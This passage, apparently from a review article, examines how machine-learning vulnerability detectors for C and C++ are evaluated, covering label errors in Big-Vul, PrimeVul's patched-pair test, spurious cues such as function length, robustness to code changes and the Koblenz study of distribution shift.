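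The effect of the labels is hard to separate from that of the split. Random label errors would normally lower a score, because a model can't predict them, but Big-Vul's errors come in batches. Suppose a commit changes 40 functions in a graphics library, and all 40 are labelled vulnerable although only one was. A random split would put about 32 of them in the training set and four in the test set. A model that learns to recognise the library's code can then flag the four test functions, and all four alarms will count as correct.

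PrimeVul prevents this by rejecting most of the labels from such commits and keeping each commit in one set. This combination could account for much of the fall, but testing that would require evaluating models on the old labels with the new split and on the new labels with the old split.

### One flaw, two versions, four outcomes

A detector can do fairly well on a mixed test set by flagging long functions or functions that copy memory. Patched pairs remove this advantage. Ding and colleagues collected 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80 per cent of their text, 564 of them in the test set. The model classifies each version separately, without knowing that they belong together. For the two versions of `greet`, there are four possible outcomes:

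| Outcome | `greet` without the length check | `greet` with the length check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged |

A model that flags both versions because of `strcpy` gets one of the two functions right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, but it gets no credit for the pair.

The table gives the results on PrimeVul in per cent. The first three models were trained on PrimeVul. GPT-4 was not, but it was prompted to reason step by step before answering.

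| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1.8 | 11.3 | 86.2 | 0.7 |
| StarCoder2 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 84.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

GPT-4 could tell the vulnerable and patched versions apart to some extent, though far too seldom to be useful. Ding and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 did no better than guessing, which is a little harsh. A coin flip gives the two versions different answers about half the time, so it gets about a quarter of the pairs right and reverses about as many. A fairer test is whether correct pairs outnumber reversed ones. GPT-4 got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

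In the same test on Big-Vul, StarCoder2 classified 35.2 per cent of pairs correctly and reversed only 2.2 per cent. The model is unlikely to be able to recognise repairs in Big-Vul but almost none in PrimeVul. A spurious cue that distinguishes old from new versions in Big-Vul, like the missing indentation in LineVul's data, may explain the result, but Ding and colleagues did not look for one.

### Scores on PrimeVul in late 2026

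Fine-tuned models still get most pairs wrong. *MiST* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on cybersecurity texts and then on PrimeVul's training set. It classified at most 21.3 per cent of the pairs correctly.

Large language models that can search the rest of the program do better. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, had one agent look for suspicious statements and a second check them. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the system classified 42 per cent of 200 PrimeVul pairs correctly and reversed the labels in only 2.5 per cent, so it could recognise some repairs. The best earlier system in their comparison classified 33.8 per cent correctly, on a test set of 435 pairs. Phoenix, another system they mention, reportedly reached 64.4 per cent, but it used both versions of each test pair and the commit message, which give away the answer.

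But the system still flagged 54 per cent of the repaired functions. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3 per cent of a project's functions were vulnerable, only about 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct. This estimate may be too low, because the system is probably less likely to flag ordinary functions than recently repaired ones.

On the full test set, where a small share of the functions are vulnerable, they cite an F1 of 39 per cent for a system called VulnAgent-R2. In the 2024 study, UniXcoder reached 21.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and about 24.5 per cent with more advanced training methods.

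*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on written descriptions of each function as well as its code and label. In the paper's system, VulnLens, GPT-5.4 describes seven aspects of each function, including data flow, memory access and the lifetime of objects. It is not given the label, and its instructions forbid it to say whether the code is safe. Its description of `greet` might mention that no visible check compares the length of `name` with the size of `buf`. A frozen language model turns the code and the descriptions into vectors, and a smaller network learns from 1,000 labelled functions how to combine them.

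On 526 PrimeVul functions, about half of them vulnerable, VulnLens had an accuracy of 75.5 per cent and an F1 of 77.2 per cent. The same detector trained on code alone, without the text descriptions of each function, had an F1 of 69.9 per cent. When Trad and colleagues gave each training function another function's description, F1 fell to 66.8 per cent, so the improvement depended on each description matching its function.

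The F1 of 77.2 per cent is not comparable with StarCoder2's 18.1, because flagging every function in this balanced set would give an F1 of 67. VulnLens found 82.3 per cent of the vulnerable functions and flagged 31.5 per cent of the safe ones. At the 2.7 per cent base rate of PrimeVul's full test set, these rates would give a precision of about 7 per cent and an F1 of about 12. A higher threshold would probably improve both, but Trad and colleagues did not test VulnLens on the full set.

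They also tested VulnLens on a second dataset, SecVulEval, without retraining it. They chose 500 functions from the same ten weakness types, half of them vulnerable, and excluded exact copies of PrimeVul functions. Accuracy fell to 66.4 per cent, and F1 fell to 65.8, about the same F1 as flagging every function would give. The share of safe functions flagged hardly changed, but VulnLens found only 64.8 per cent of the vulnerable ones.

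The drop in accuracy could be due to overfitting to PrimeVul, but SecVulEval may also be harder or have less reliable labels. Two language models that had no special training on PrimeVul lost even more accuracy on SecVulEval. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 71.3 to 58.8 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67.9 to 49.8 per cent, which is no better than chance.

Every model also missed some PrimeVul functions because the functions' own code does not show why they are labeled vulnerable. In one comparison, VulnLens and all three language models missed `seq_buf_alloc`, a short function that does little more than allocate memory.

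## Word counts match deep models (2025): spurious cues and missing context

Most functions in the standard datasets may be like `seq_buf_alloc`, whose own code does not show why it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, inspected several hundred functions and concluded that more than 90 per cent were impossible to judge without code from outside the function. They also trained a simple classifier using only word counts, and on two of three datasets it scored almost as well as the best published detectors. They argue that high scores on these datasets are therefore no evidence that a detector finds vulnerabilities.

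This criticism applies to most of the field. Risse and colleagues found 81 papers on learned detection in leading journals and conferences from 2020 to 2024, and 71 of them define the task as classifying single functions.

### Reading 300 functions

Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of them independently read every function, its fixing commit and any CVE record, which took more than 150 hours. They judged that 151 of the 300 functions had caused a vulnerability: 39 from Big-Vul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

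The researchers then checked whether each of the 151 functions contained enough code to identify the flaw, and none did. In 73 cases, identifying it depended on another function that the code calls, and in 64, on the arguments that callers pass in. The remaining 14 depended on type definitions, global settings or the system running the program.

One of these functions comes from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite (CVE-2021-29599). A much simplified version looks like this:

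```c
int split(struct array *input, int parts) {
    if (input->size % parts != 0) return ERROR;
    int part_size = input->size / parts;
    /* ... divide the array ... */
}
```

The first line of the body checks that the array divides evenly. To calculate the remainder, the processor has to divide by `parts`, so the program crashes if `parts` is 0. Suppose two programs use this function:

```c
split(input, 4);                /* program A */
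split(input, read_int(file));   /* program B */
```

Program A can never crash here, but anyone who can supply a file containing a 0 can crash program B. The text of `split` is the same in both programs, so a function-level detector must give the same output for both.

Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each would cause a vulnerability, succeeding for 82. One of the functions copies fields from one record to another, which is harmless until a caller passes a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) instead of a record.

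The result for safe functions is less convincing. Almost any C function that takes a pointer will crash if the caller passes null. Even the repaired `greet` would, because `strlen` would try to read the missing name. Most programmers would blame the caller. Yet when Risse and colleagues judged the vulnerable functions, they blamed the called function whenever a check in either the caller or the called function would have fixed the problem.

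They also applied a strict standard to the vulnerable functions. Even the original `greet` would count as impossible to judge, although its text clearly shows what Black calls a weakness, which a programmer would usually want to fix.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient standard and found a lower figure. It gave the language model Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions with a summary of each flaw, and asked whether the code alone was enough for a correct verdict. The model classified 99 of them (72 per cent) as needing evidence from outside the function. A function-level detector could in principle get the other 39 right.

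### The word-count experiment

Detectors score surprisingly well, given how often the text leaves open whether a function is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues tested how much of that score is possible without using the code's structure. They counted how often each word occurs in a function and gave the counts to a gradient-boosting classifier, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

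The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is a calculation from the share of vulnerable functions.

| Dataset and measure | Best published detector | Word counts only | Same answer for every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 96 | 86 | 9 (always "vulnerable") |
| Devign, F1 | 68 | 62 | 65 (always "vulnerable") |
| Devign, accuracy | 68 | 63 | 52 (always "not vulnerable") |
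| DiverseVul, F1 | 48 | 11 | 10 (always "vulnerable") |

On Devign, F1 is not very informative, because flagging everything as vulnerable scores higher than word counts do and almost as high as the best detector. Accuracy is more useful, and word counts alone achieve about 70 per cent of the best detector's accuracy gain over always answering "not vulnerable".

DiverseVul is the exception, because word counts were almost useless on it. The detector that reached 48 per cent must therefore have used something else, which could be real information about flaws or a spurious cue that word counts do not capture.

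Formatting is one such cue. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found spaces at the ends of lines in 59 per cent of the Big-Vul functions that fixing commits had changed, but in only 2.3 per cent of the others. A network that reads spaces could exploit this difference, but a word counter would normally ignore it. Big-Vul therefore probably contains other cues, such as names that identify a library whose functions were mislabelled in batches.

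The problem persists with cleaner data. Bian and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on PrimeVul, which has stricter labels and is split by date. The model reached an F1 of 26.6 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for CodeBERT. In the 2018 Draper study, a bag-of-words model also scored close to the neural networks.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Risse and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

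1. The text of a single function does not contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable.
2. Detectors that see only this text nevertheless get high scores.
3. Their scores must therefore come from something other than recognising vulnerabilities.

A detector can't be certain without the missing information, but it can still make a good guess. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 functions that copy text without checking its length and 1,000 that check first. Nobody could tell from the code of any one function whether it is vulnerable. But if callers make 200 of the unchecked functions exploitable, and 10 of the checked ones are vulnerable for some other reason, a detector that flags every unchecked function finds 95 per cent of the vulnerable ones with a precision of 20 per cent. The missing length check is a real cue, not a spurious one.

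However, its F1 would be only 33 per cent. The best score a model can reach without spurious cues falls as the answers depend more on code it cannot see, so the argument is strongest where scores are very high. Reaching an F1 of 96 per cent on Big-Vul without such cues would require almost every function to be classifiable from its text alone.

The wrong labels in Big-Vul lead to the same conclusion, even without considering context. If only 39 per cent of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, a perfect detector would flag only those, so its recall against the labels would be 39 per cent and its F1 at most 56. The published detector's F1 of 96 and the word counter's 86 are far too high for models that recognise only real vulnerabilities. They must be predicting which functions a security commit changed, which is what the labels record.

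On DiverseVul and PrimeVul the published scores are low enough to leave room for honest guessing, so the argument has much less force there.

The word-count experiment shows that a model can score well without using the code's structure, but not that the larger models work that way. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this, although they elsewhere call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation". Some word counts are also legitimate evidence of vulnerability. A function that calls `memcpy` five times has more chances to overflow a buffer than one that never calls it. A 2026 comparison of 68 language models on patched pairs also found some usable signal in the text of functions.

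### Changes that leave behaviour intact

Changing the code without changing what it does is a more direct test of what a model relies on. Adding a comment to `greet` leaves the overflow in place, so a detector that had recognised the overflow should give the same result.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tried 11 such changes on six transformers, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa. On Devign, the models' average accuracy was 65.7 per cent before any changes. The effect depended greatly on the type of change:

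| Change to the test functions | Loss of accuracy on Devign, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding white space | below 1 on average |
| Renaming the function or its parameters | about 1 or less |
| Removing comments | about 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Adding a comment that contains code from the training set | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Adding an extra function and a call to it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

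Renaming had little effect, though the test did not rename local variables. Adding code, either in a comment or as an extra function, reduced accuracy more. Always answering "not vulnerable" would have been right for 54.4 per cent of the functions, so a loss of 11 points is enough to leave an average model no better than that.

The average loss over all 11 changes was only 2.5 points. This understates how often the models' answers changed, because answers that became right offset those that became wrong.

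The usual remedy is to make the same kind of change to the training data, so the model learns to ignore it. Risse and Böhme tested whether this also protects against changes the model has not seen. The table gives the average change in score, in points, compared with ordinary training and testing.

| Training data | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker's data, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −2.5 | −4.3 |
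| Same change as in the test set | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| A different change | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same change used in testing recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but training on a different change left accuracy slightly lower than with no such training. The models had learned to ignore particular changes, such as an extra comment, without learning that code which never runs is irrelevant in general. Training on a random mixture of the other changes helped but did not fully restore accuracy.

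### VulnPatchPairs

In the same study, Risse and Böhme also tested small changes that should alter the answer. Devign contains functions from before a fix but not their repaired versions. The researchers retrieved the repaired versions from the histories of FFmpeg and QEMU and built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 13,100 pairs. It appeared a year before PrimeVul's test on patched pairs.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the six models.

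| | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Devign | 65.7 | 43.4 |
| Trained on VulnPatchPairs | 55.9 | 59.8 |

Guessing would be right half the time on the pairs of flawed and repaired code. The best model trained on Devign was right 52.7 per cent of the time, so none of the six could usefully tell the two apart. Training on the pairs helped a little, but the models then did poorly on ordinary Devign functions.

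The lowest scores are hard to trust. A model that cannot tell the two versions apart should still score about 50 per cent, but CodeBERT's accuracy was 29.4 per cent. To score that low, it must have labelled more pairs the wrong way round than correctly, by a margin of 41 per cent of all pairs. On PrimeVul, the same kind of model reversed fewer than 1 per cent of pairs. The recall and false positive rate that Risse and Böhme report for CodeBERT also imply an accuracy of 37 per cent rather than 29.4, perhaps because the figures come from different stages of training.

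### Ranking, abstaining and adding context

Detectors can rank functions by how likely they are to be vulnerable, rather than labeling each one vulnerable or safe. A team with time to review 200 functions could start with the highest-scoring ones, and many wrong answers would then matter less. AUC measures the quality of such a ranking, and Bian and colleagues report an AUC of 0.836 for CodeBERT on PrimeVul.

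But sorting the functions by length alone gave an AUC of 0.813. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27 per cent of functions in the shortest fifth are vulnerable, compared with 9.38 per cent in the longest fifth. A reviewer can find the long functions without a neural network, and they also take the longest to read. When Bian and colleagues compared only functions of similar length, CodeBERT's AUC fell to 0.670. That is still well above the 0.5 expected from a random order, so the model adds something, though much less than its original AUC suggests.

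Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector could abstain when a function's text is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. It would then abstain on every vulnerable function they examined, by their count, but could still attempt about 28 per cent by the count in *Graph Is the Verifier*.

An alternative is to supply the missing code. *VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel. A function uses the result of `devm_kasprintf` without checking it. `devm_kasprintf` can return a null pointer when memory runs out, but the calling function's code doesn't show this. The small language model Qwen3-4B consistently judged the code safe until it also received the source of `devm_kasprintf`.

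However, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that simply adding the surrounding code does not effectively solve the problem. The system in *Graph Is the Verifier* instead lets a model look up callers, called functions and the path of the data as needed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples of such investigations classified 37.8 per cent of PrimeVul pairs correctly, on projects that were not in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model that saw only the function, scored 27.3 per cent. JitVul, an earlier system that can also look up callers and called functions, scored 5.1 per cent, so access to context is not enough unless the system looks up the right code.

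Risse and colleagues warn that supplying context will not make a dataset's scores a better measure of vulnerability detection if a model can score well while ignoring that context.

### Reporting the conditions

A detector could also state the conditions under which a function is unsafe and leave the user to check whether they hold. For `greet`, it would report that the copy overflows if a caller passes a name of 20 letters or more.

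Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built a system called Creed on this idea. It asks a language model what the programmer seems to have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable and when it would fail. In one login function, the programmer returned the same error for an unknown address and a wrong password so that attackers could not find out who has an account. Creed found that the function hashes the password, which is slow, only if the account exists, so attackers can still tell from the response time.

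Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 functions whose vulnerabilities became public between September 2025 and March 2026. It correctly explained 39 of the vulnerabilities. For 33 of the 50 functions, it reported the vulnerability in the original version but not in the patched one.

This took 310 findings, or 7.9 for each known flaw. Many of the extra findings were reasonable. Liu and Böhme checked the first one for every function, and 37 of the 50 described a real flaw, though often not the one they were looking for. Of the 13 mistakes, 10 described a danger that other code in the program already prevented, as one would expect from a system that is given one function at a time. Every function in the test had a known vulnerability, so the results don't show how many findings a developer would have to read for ordinary code.

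### Penalising reversed verdicts

Another option is to train a detector not to rely on the wrong cues. In November 2026, Bian and colleagues studied a mistake they call fix reversal, in which a detector gives the repaired version of a function a higher risk score than the flawed one. CodeBERT ranked the flawed version higher in only 41.9 per cent of PrimeVul's 564 test pairs, and three similar models did so in 42.3 to 45.6 per cent.

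Length explains much of this. A repair usually adds code, as in `greet`, and 475 of the 564 repaired functions are longer than the originals. A model that has learned to associate length with vulnerability will therefore tend to rate the repaired version as riskier.

Bian and colleagues tested the effect of length by padding the flawed versions with unrelated comments. On 133 pairs in which the repair had added code, CodeBERT ranked 12 per cent correctly before the padding, 83 per cent when both versions were the same length, and 91 per cent when the flawed version was longer. With comments made only of hyphens, the last two figures were 28 and 45 per cent, so the wording of the padding mattered as well as its length.

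Their remedy, CFVul, changes CodeBERT in three ways. CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, which often cuts off the repair in a long one, so CFVul reads the whole function in overlapping windows. During training, it adds a penalty for each patched pair:

```
penalty = log(1 + exp(f(repaired) − f(flawed)))
```

Here f is the model's raw score before it is converted into a probability. The penalty is 2.13 if the repaired version scores 2 points higher than the flawed one, but only 0.13 if the flawed version scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the model to score the flawed version higher.

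In the third change, the final layers receive the function's length as a separate number. When CFVul examines new code, it replaces the true length with each of 32 fixed lengths and averages the results, so this number no longer makes a long function look riskier than a short one.

| PrimeVul test set | CodeBERT | CFVul |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 41.9% | 59.4% |
| The same, where the repair added over 15% to the length | 25.8% | 48.4% |
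| F1 | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| Recall | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| AUC, all functions | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| AUC, functions of similar length | 0.670 | 0.675 |

CFVul ordered the pairs considerably better, but it still got about two in five wrong and found fewer vulnerable functions. Bian and colleagues attribute the lower F1 to the loss of length as a cue. Long functions in PrimeVul are more often vulnerable, so using length helps a model's score.

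With only the windows and the penalty, the model achieved most of the improvement without that sacrifice, putting 58.1 per cent of pairs in the right order with an F1 of 21.9. However, it was worse at comparing functions of similar length, with an AUC of 0.632. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

CFVul seems to have become less sensitive to length without becoming much better at recognising repairs. When Bian and colleagues added ordinary comments to the flawed versions so that both versions in each pair were the same length, CFVul ranked 80 per cent of the 133 pairs correctly, compared with 83 per cent for CodeBERT. They did not test changes that look like repairs but leave the flaw in place, such as a length check in `greet` that still accepts a 20-letter name.

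## The Koblenz study (2026): accuracy on new patterns, new projects and later vulnerabilities

A detector that relies on cues such as length can do well until it is tested on code where those cues no longer match the label. Performance fell sharply on new data in both the ReVeal and PrimeVul experiments, but projects, dates, labels and base rates all changed together. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026), a study from the University of Koblenz in Germany, measured three kinds of distribution shift separately. It also tested whether a function's distance from the training data can warn of a wrong answer.

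### Five groups of patched pairs

All the data consists of patched pairs, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Ievtushenko and colleagues took the pairs from PrimeVul and two other cleaned datasets, TitanVul and VulGate. They kept seven types of memory and resource flaw in C and C++, including buffer overflows and use after free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. After removing comments and duplicates, they had 8,065 pairs and set aside 845 of them for testing.

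To test accuracy on new repair patterns, the Koblenz study first grouped similar repairs within each flaw type. It counted short runs of characters in only the lines that each repair had changed, giving more weight to runs that are rare in other repairs. It then grouped the repairs with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each repair to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its repairs, and repeats. CWE-119 had 104 clusters, and CWE-415 (releasing the same memory twice) had 17.

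Two repairs that add `if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;` and `if (strlen(title) >= sizeof(line)) return;` would probably share a cluster. But the method compares spelling, so a length check written differently could count as a new pattern.

The table shows how often CodeBERT, fine-tuned on the training pairs, classified both versions correctly.

| Test group | Pairs | Both versions correct |
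|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, and new pairs with a known repair pattern | 238 and 160 | 39.5% |
| Known flaw type, new repair pattern | 178 | 22.5% |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 | 121 | 19.8% |
| Projects absent from the training data | 148 | 18.9% |

The researchers first withheld whole projects, such as the database PostgreSQL, then the 2024 vulnerabilities from what remained, and finally whole clusters of repairs. Each pair is therefore in only one group, but the shifts can still overlap because a pair from a withheld project may also date from 2024 or have an unfamiliar repair.

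CodeBERT's accuracy over the whole test set was 61.4 per cent. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as CodeBERT has. Its accuracy was 62.7 per cent, about one point higher.

### New projects against later vulnerabilities

CodeBERT's accuracy was 51.7 per cent on new projects and 57.4 per cent on later vulnerabilities. Its overall score implies about 65 per cent for the other three groups together. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that new projects reduce accuracy the most, but with groups this small, the six-point gap between new projects and later vulnerabilities could easily be chance.

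The pairs give better evidence. The published rates for these two groups imply the following counts:

| Outcome | New projects | Later vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28 | 24 |
| Both flagged | 52 | 42 |
| Both cleared | 45 | 49 |
| Reversed | 23 | 6 |

On later vulnerabilities, correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by four to one, so CodeBERT could still recognise some repairs. On new projects, the two numbers are so close that guessing could explain them. Fewer than 25 per cent of pairs are correct under shift, mostly because CodeBERT usually gives both versions the same answer. Ievtushenko and colleagues instead argue from this figure that the model "systematically" misjudges repairs.

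The Koblenz study also reports that CodeBERT missed 45.5 per cent of later vulnerabilities and about 45.9 per cent of the flaws in new projects. There is no real difference between these figures, although the study states that later vulnerabilities cause the most missed flaws. The two groups do differ in false alarms. CodeBERT flagged 50.7 per cent of the repaired functions in new projects and about 40 per cent of those from later vulnerabilities.

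Splitting a dataset by date can also change its mix of vulnerability types. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), a study of automated repair, reports that out-of-bounds writes make up less than 7 per cent of PrimeVul's training set and more than 16 per cent of its later test set. Such a change can by itself raise or lower a model's score, because accuracy differs between types. In the Koblenz test, CodeBERT's accuracy was 72.2 per cent on out-of-bounds writes and 54.2 per cent on use after free, where the line that releases the memory may be far from the line that uses it.

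### Measuring the distance to the training data

Ievtushenko and colleagues calculate the distance in three steps. First, they pass a function through CodeBERT and take h, the vector of a marker token at the start of the input, which collects information from the rest of the code. The vector from the third of CodeBERT's 12 layers worked best.

Next, they whiten the vector. In CodeBERT's raw vectors, a few directions vary far more than the others and dominate any comparison. Whitening puts all directions on the same scale:

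```
z = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) × Uᵀ × (h − μ)
```

Here μ is the average training vector, U contains the directions in which the training vectors vary, and Λ contains the variance in each direction. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose there are only two directions, with typical spreads of 10 and 0.1, and two functions lie at (20, 0.1) and (20, −0.1) from the average. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is almost exactly 1. Whitening divides each coordinate by the spread in that direction, giving (2, 1) and (2, −1). The difference in the second direction is now large enough to lower the similarity to 0.6.

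Finally, they find the k training examples most similar to the function, average the similarities, and subtract the result from 1:

```
distance(x) = 1 − (1/k) × Σ over the k nearest examples n of cos(z[x], z[n])
```

A single neighbour (k = 1) worked best, probably because code is familiar if it resembles even one training example. The similarity of 0.6 above would give a distance of 0.4.

The researchers tested how well the measure separates the three shifted groups from familiar code. Whitening raised the mean AUC from 0.710 to 0.739, while using 100 neighbours lowered it to 0.598. They appear to have chosen these settings on the same test groups, which would make 0.739 slightly too high.

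### How useful is the warning?

They then sorted the 1,690 test functions by distance into ten equal bins. CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 83.4 per cent in the nearest bin to 47.9 per cent in the farthest, which is the paper's headline loss of over 35 points. Each of these two bins can contain functions from several groups, so the figure does not measure the loss from any one kind of shift.

For an individual function, distance is a weak sign that CodeBERT's answer is wrong. Ranking functions by distance separated its wrong answers from its right ones with an AUC of 0.593. A team could still use distance to decide which answers to ignore, since accuracy was 71.6 per cent in the nearest three bins and 53.4 per cent in the farthest four. But even in the nearest three, CodeBERT flagged a third of the repaired functions as vulnerable.

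The distance was calculated from CodeBERT's vectors, but it also predicted Qwen2.5-Coder's errors to some extent. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0 per cent in the nearest bin to 53.9 per cent in the farthest. Its average confidence fell only from about 81 to 78 per cent, so a user who looked only at confidence would hardly have noticed the drop in accuracy.

Greater distance from the training data did not always mean lower accuracy, however. The 2024 vulnerabilities were the farthest, at 0.705 on average, compared with about 0.65 for new projects and new patterns, but accuracy was lower on new projects than on the 2024 vulnerabilities.

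### Why repaired code raises alarms

CodeBERT condenses each version of `greet` into one vector. The lines that both versions share largely determine these vectors, so the vectors are close together, and a classifier has to place its boundary in the narrow gap between them.

Ievtushenko and colleagues tried to widen the gap with contrastive training, which pulls examples with the same label together and pushes examples with different labels apart. Accuracy rose only from 60.5 to 61.4 per cent, and false alarms on repaired code rose from 39.5 to 41.9 per cent.

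Putting more weight on the pairs may work better. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, add a penalty whenever a vulnerable function and another with the opposite label have similar vectors:

```
penalty = w × log(1 + exp((cos(z[a], z[b]) − m) / τ))
```

The constants m and τ set where the penalty begins and how steeply it rises. The weight w is 1 for unrelated functions and larger for the two versions of one function. This model classified 32.6 per cent of pairs from the Linux kernel correctly, compared with 20.6 per cent for the best earlier model tested.

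To study the false alarms, the Koblenz researchers compared each repaired test function's distance to its ten nearest vulnerable training examples with its distance to its ten nearest repaired ones, then sorted the functions by the difference. CodeBERT flagged 9.4 per cent of the tenth that leaned most towards the repaired examples and 58.8 per cent of the tenth that leaned most towards the vulnerable ones. The repaired `greet`, for example, might have vulnerable neighbours that also copy a name into a small array but never check the name's length.

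This pattern is partly a result of the network's design and training. The same network produces the vectors and classifies the functions, and it was trained to separate vulnerable code from repaired code, so functions near the vulnerable examples should receive more alarms. Closeness to those examples helps predict false alarms, but the result does not show that closeness causes them.

All these scores depend on the patch, which someone looking for an unknown flaw would not have. When a pair exceeded 1,500 characters, the researchers kept only the lines that the patch changed, with up to eight lines of surrounding code. This prevented CodeBERT's 512-token limit from cutting off the flaw. Without a patch, a user would have to run the detector on the whole function. The test also contains no ordinary safe functions, so it does not measure how many alarms the detector would raise in a project.

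### Other tests on unseen projects

In *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026) used ordinary functions as well as repaired ones. They trained a small graph network, VulGNN, on DiverseVul and five earlier datasets, then tested it on 95 projects kept out of training. The table compares its F1 (%) with published results for other detectors on the same data.

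| Detector | Parameters | Random split | 95 unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulGNN | 1.1 million | 40.4 | 18.2 |
| CodeT5 Small | 60 million | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 41.7 | 14.7 |
| ReVeal | 1.3 million | 29.8 | 8.7 |

The base rate accounts for much of this drop. Judging by the published scores, about 8 per cent of the functions in the random test were vulnerable, but only 3.7 per cent of those in the unseen projects. If VulGNN had kept its recall and false positive rate, its F1 would still have fallen to about 28. The remaining ten points reflect worse detection, since its recall fell from 44.6 to 20.7 per cent.

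The VulGNN result agrees with the Koblenz finding that new projects are hard, but the errors differ. VulGNN's false positive rate fell from 6.6 to 4.1 per cent on unseen projects, whereas CodeBERT in the Koblenz test raised more false alarms on new projects than on later code. This is probably because most safe functions in VulGNN's data are ordinary code, while every safe function in the Koblenz data closely resembles a flawed one.

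Simple models do no better on a new project. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes detectors trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from about 0.64 on a random split to between 0.43 and 0.44 on QEMU. Reading the 10 per cent of QEMU's functions that one of these models ranked highest would uncover 10.5 per cent of the vulnerable ones, compared with about 10 per cent for functions chosen at random. Replacing the names in the code improved the results slightly, which suggests that the models had relied on some names specific to FFmpeg.

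### VentiVul: vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built a test called VentiVul from 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards. It has 263 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. With the other functions from the same files, it contains 13,326 functions, of which about 2 per cent are vulnerable.

The Koblenz study trained ReVeal and LineVul on each of four older datasets. On VentiVul, their F1 was between 3.5 and 8.7 per cent, while flagging every function would give 3.9 per cent. No detector classified more than 5.4 per cent of the pairs correctly. Four open-weight language models released before May 2025 classified at most 5.8 per cent correctly.

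LineVul trained on Big-Vul had an F1 of 91 per cent on Big-Vul and 6.9 per cent on VentiVul. It flagged 92 of the 263 vulnerable functions, all of them in Chromium, and also flagged the repaired versions of 86 of these. Because many of Big-Vul's wrongly labelled functions come from Chromium, the model may have learned to recognise Chromium's code instead of vulnerabilities.

Time is unlikely to explain most of that loss. The same model scored only 13.1 on ICVul, another collection of older fixing commits, so changing the dataset was enough to make it fail. VentiVul also has a much lower proportion of vulnerable code than Big-Vul. The Koblenz figures are better evidence about the effect of later vulnerabilities because they come from one balanced dataset, and they show a smaller effect.

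### Can better data restore the loss?

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* argues for better training data. Its researchers built a training set, TitanVul, by having language models check the fixes in seven public datasets, which left 38,863 vulnerable functions. They built a separate test, BenchVul, with 50 manually reviewed pairs for each of 25 dangerous weakness types. The table gives UniXcoder's accuracy in per cent.

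| Training data | Test set from the same data | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 77.6 | 51.9 |
| All seven datasets combined | 55.6 | 64.7 |
| TitanVul | 58.4 | 76.7 |
| TitanVul and synthetic examples | | 87.4 |

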